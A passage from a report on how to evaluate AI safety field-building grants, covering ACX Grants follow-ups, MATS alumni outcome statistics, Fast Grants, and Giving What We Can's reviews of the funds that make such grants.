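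Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. A fund looking for rare, enormous successes should arguably fail more often. The ratings don't show how large the successes were, so they aren't enough to judge whether the fund took the right amount of risk.

He published only two of the individual assessments, because a harsh or mistaken review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's managers saw the full version and found it useful. No similar review seems to have covered the fund's later grants, which make up more than 95% of the total.

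### ACX Grants after one to three years

Astral Codex Ten published a longer follow-up of ACX Grants in mid-2025. Scott Alexander asked the 2021 grantees for three-year updates and the 2024 grantees for one-year updates, then added his own comments. The list covers 73 grants for many causes, including AI safety. About 17 grantees sent no new update, so he relied on older reports and public websites, but he found nothing for two of them. Two other grantees had returned the money.

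Some of the results were clearly field-building. Luca De Leo, who had received help to get started in AI safety research, was running a group at the University of Buenos Aires. Good Ancestors, which grew out of an exploratory grant to an Australian lobbyist, gave evidence on AI safety to an Australian Senate inquiry and was the only non-profit to give oral evidence there. According to his 2025 results, Alexander later gave Good Ancestors another $65,000, but this shows only that the original funder was satisfied.

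Other grantees entered AI safety without having planned to. A team that had planned to speed up drug trials switched to AI safety after GPT-4 came out, and a candidate who lost an election joined an AI policy think tank. A follow-up that checked only the stated aims would count both as failures, but counting any later work in AI safety as a success might credit the grants with careers that the grantees would have found anyway.

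The Seattle voting grant shows how much discretion an evaluator has in judging success. The grantees campaigned for approval voting, which lets people support as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival system, instant-runoff voting, on the same ballot, and it won. Alexander asked whether this counted as a success, then included the instant-runoff vote in his list of grantees' accomplishments.

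He also tried to estimate the value of the whole programme, which had cost about $3 million. Companies that began with ACX Grants were worth roughly $50 million, and an early investor might have received 5% of them, or $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to such companies. If the rest, which were charitable, did equally well, they were worth another $10 million, bringing the total to $12.5 million, about four times the cost.

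Alexander offered this calculation as a sanity check, and it depends heavily on one company, Manifold. Investors had valued Manifold at $22 million, but it was struggling to find revenue. Without Manifold, the calculation gives $7 million. The method also assumes that the charities performed as well as the companies, which is what a donor would want to find out.

He was disappointed that grants to people with impressive credentials usually did better than bets on small, scrappy start-ups. Innovate Animal Ag, one of the standout successes, had a founder from Yale and Google and already had money from Open Philanthropy. A fund that favored people with such credentials would have more successes to report, but more of them might have happened without its money.

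He was most impressed by the lobbying groups but warned that lobbyists may just be better than scientists at sounding successful. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention from better groups.

### Asking people what influenced them

Coefficient Giving's field-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023 about how they got there, partly to evaluate its own grants. In 2023 it asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without showing them any options. Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 respondents listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were listed most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%).

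The answers are more convincing because the question was open-ended. Respondents could have named a partner or a book, and many did name writers. However, the team mainly chose people who were already doing work it valued or seemed likely to do so, so the survey missed students who attended the same groups and went into other careers, such as banking. Having 82 people name a university group would be impressive if the groups had 1,000 members, but much less so if they had 20,000.

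Respondents may also name a programme that changed only the timing of their careers. In an endorsement Bergal published, one person credited a career grant and a fellowship with a much faster start in AI governance, but would probably have entered the field eventually. Bergal thinks field-building is underrated compared with direct research and policy work, but admits to having no rigorous way to compare them.

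### Who the 80% of MATS alumni are

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving cited MATS's report that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. MATS used the same figure in advertisements for its summer 2026 programme. One applied it to alumni in general, but another specified people who had graduated before 2025. The restriction is sensible because recent graduates may still be looking for work, but the first advertisement didn't mention it. By the autumn of 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gave the figure as 75% and the number of participants as 631, without explaining the change.

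An earlier survey shows how much such figures depend on who answers. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes responded, or 46% of roughly 157. Of those who responded, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on AI alignment or control. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were working in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field are often less inclined to answer surveys about it, so the 78% may be too high.

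The 78% also combines the 49% of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment with the 29% who were doing research independently. As with BlueDot's career grantees, some of the independent researchers may have counted as successes only because a funder was paying them.

MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. In an unsigned analysis, MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper bound. The breakdown by cohort looks unreliable, since it puts 94% of the newest cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies.

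When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people in the same survey mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. New skills add to what the field can do, but a better CV may only help one good candidate get a job that another would have filled, in which case the field gains only the difference in how well the two would do it.

To measure its effect, MATS would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't take part. The 63 people on the waiting list for its summer 2026 programme are a promising comparison group. About 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 reached the last stage, and MATS made about 120 offers, according to MATS (2026). The same analysis found that applications predict only a modest part of how mentors later rate fellows, so people just above and just below the cutoff for an offer may be fairly similar.

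Suppose that two years later 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waiting list (an invented figure) work in AI safety. MATS would then have added 20 percentage points, or 24 people out of 120, instead of the 96 one might infer from the headline 80%. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the real number could be anywhere from 7 to 41.

The difference affects the cost per person. Each fellow receives $1,250 a week for living expenses and $2,000 a week for computing over 12 weeks, or $39,000 in total. For 120 fellows, that is $4.68 million, excluding housing, offices and staff. Dividing by 96 gives about $49,000 for each person working in the field, while dividing by 24 gives $195,000.

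Even the waiting list is an imperfect comparison, because some people on it may receive late offers and others will join similar programmes or apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS could partly solve this by drawing lots for its last 20 places among applicants whom mentors rated equally, then following everyone in the draw for several years. The Warsaw engineers could do the same if sixty suitable people applied for thirty places, though they would need to combine results from several courses.

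Ryan Kidd of MATS has acknowledged that many of the applicants it rejects are very capable. Kidd thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who get their own funding, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. Kidd also thinks an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

### Whether speed changes what happens

Medical research offers some evidence on quick grants. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the economist Tyler Cowen, with Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu, ran Fast Grants for scientists already studying the disease. Reviewers decided within 48 hours on requests for $10,000 to $500,000, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The programme received 4,000 serious applications within a week and made more than 260 grants in 2020 (RealKM, 2021).

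When the organisers of Fast Grants later surveyed recipients, 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months (Marginal Revolution, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, 2021). One example was SalivaDirect, a successful spit test from Yale. Its developers couldn't get timely money from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

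If recipients are right, even established scientists at rich universities can lose a project because money arrives too late. But recipients have reason to speak well of a funder that helped them, and they can't be sure what would have happened otherwise. The organisers could have tested these claims by finding out how many of the thousands of unsuccessful applicants went ahead with their projects anyway. The survey results also don't separate small grants from large ones, so they don't show whether $25,000 would have worked as well as $250,000.

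Getting money a few months sooner was unusually valuable during the pandemic, but how much it matters for AI safety grants varies. J might have lost his post at the British ministry if the money had come late, while an evening course can often start the following term if its funding is delayed.

### Reviews of the funders themselves

Donors who can't judge individual grants can try to judge the people who make them. Giving What We Can does this by reviewing funds and charity evaluators. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covered the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's Longtermism Fund (later renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund), both of which supported AI safety. Giving What We Can spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

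The reviewers recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview. The Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and could put much more money to use, but it needed to document its reasons for grants better and answer applicants faster. Longview had solid procedures and generally followed them in the grants they examined. The reviewers found no good reason to prefer one fund to the other, so they split their own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two.

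These reviews mostly assessed whether each fund made sensible decisions rather than what its grantees achieved. That may be the best a reviewer can do in ten days when results take years and depend on a few rare successes, but it leaves open whether careful reasoning leads to better grants in this field. Both recommendations also rested partly on Giving What We Can knowing of no clearly better option.

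*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed another review of both funds among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but both funds then decided to close. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators to replace them, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Only one was available and ready for review, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which doesn't work on AI safety.

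Donors who want to follow Giving What We Can's advice on AI safety therefore have to wait. It has received money for the Risks and Resilience Fund since October, and will hold at least part of it until it finishes new fund reviews in early 2027. Those reviews should include the Transformative AI Fund. If none of the funds is good enough, Giving What We Can expects its own researchers to choose the grants, with advice from experts in the field.
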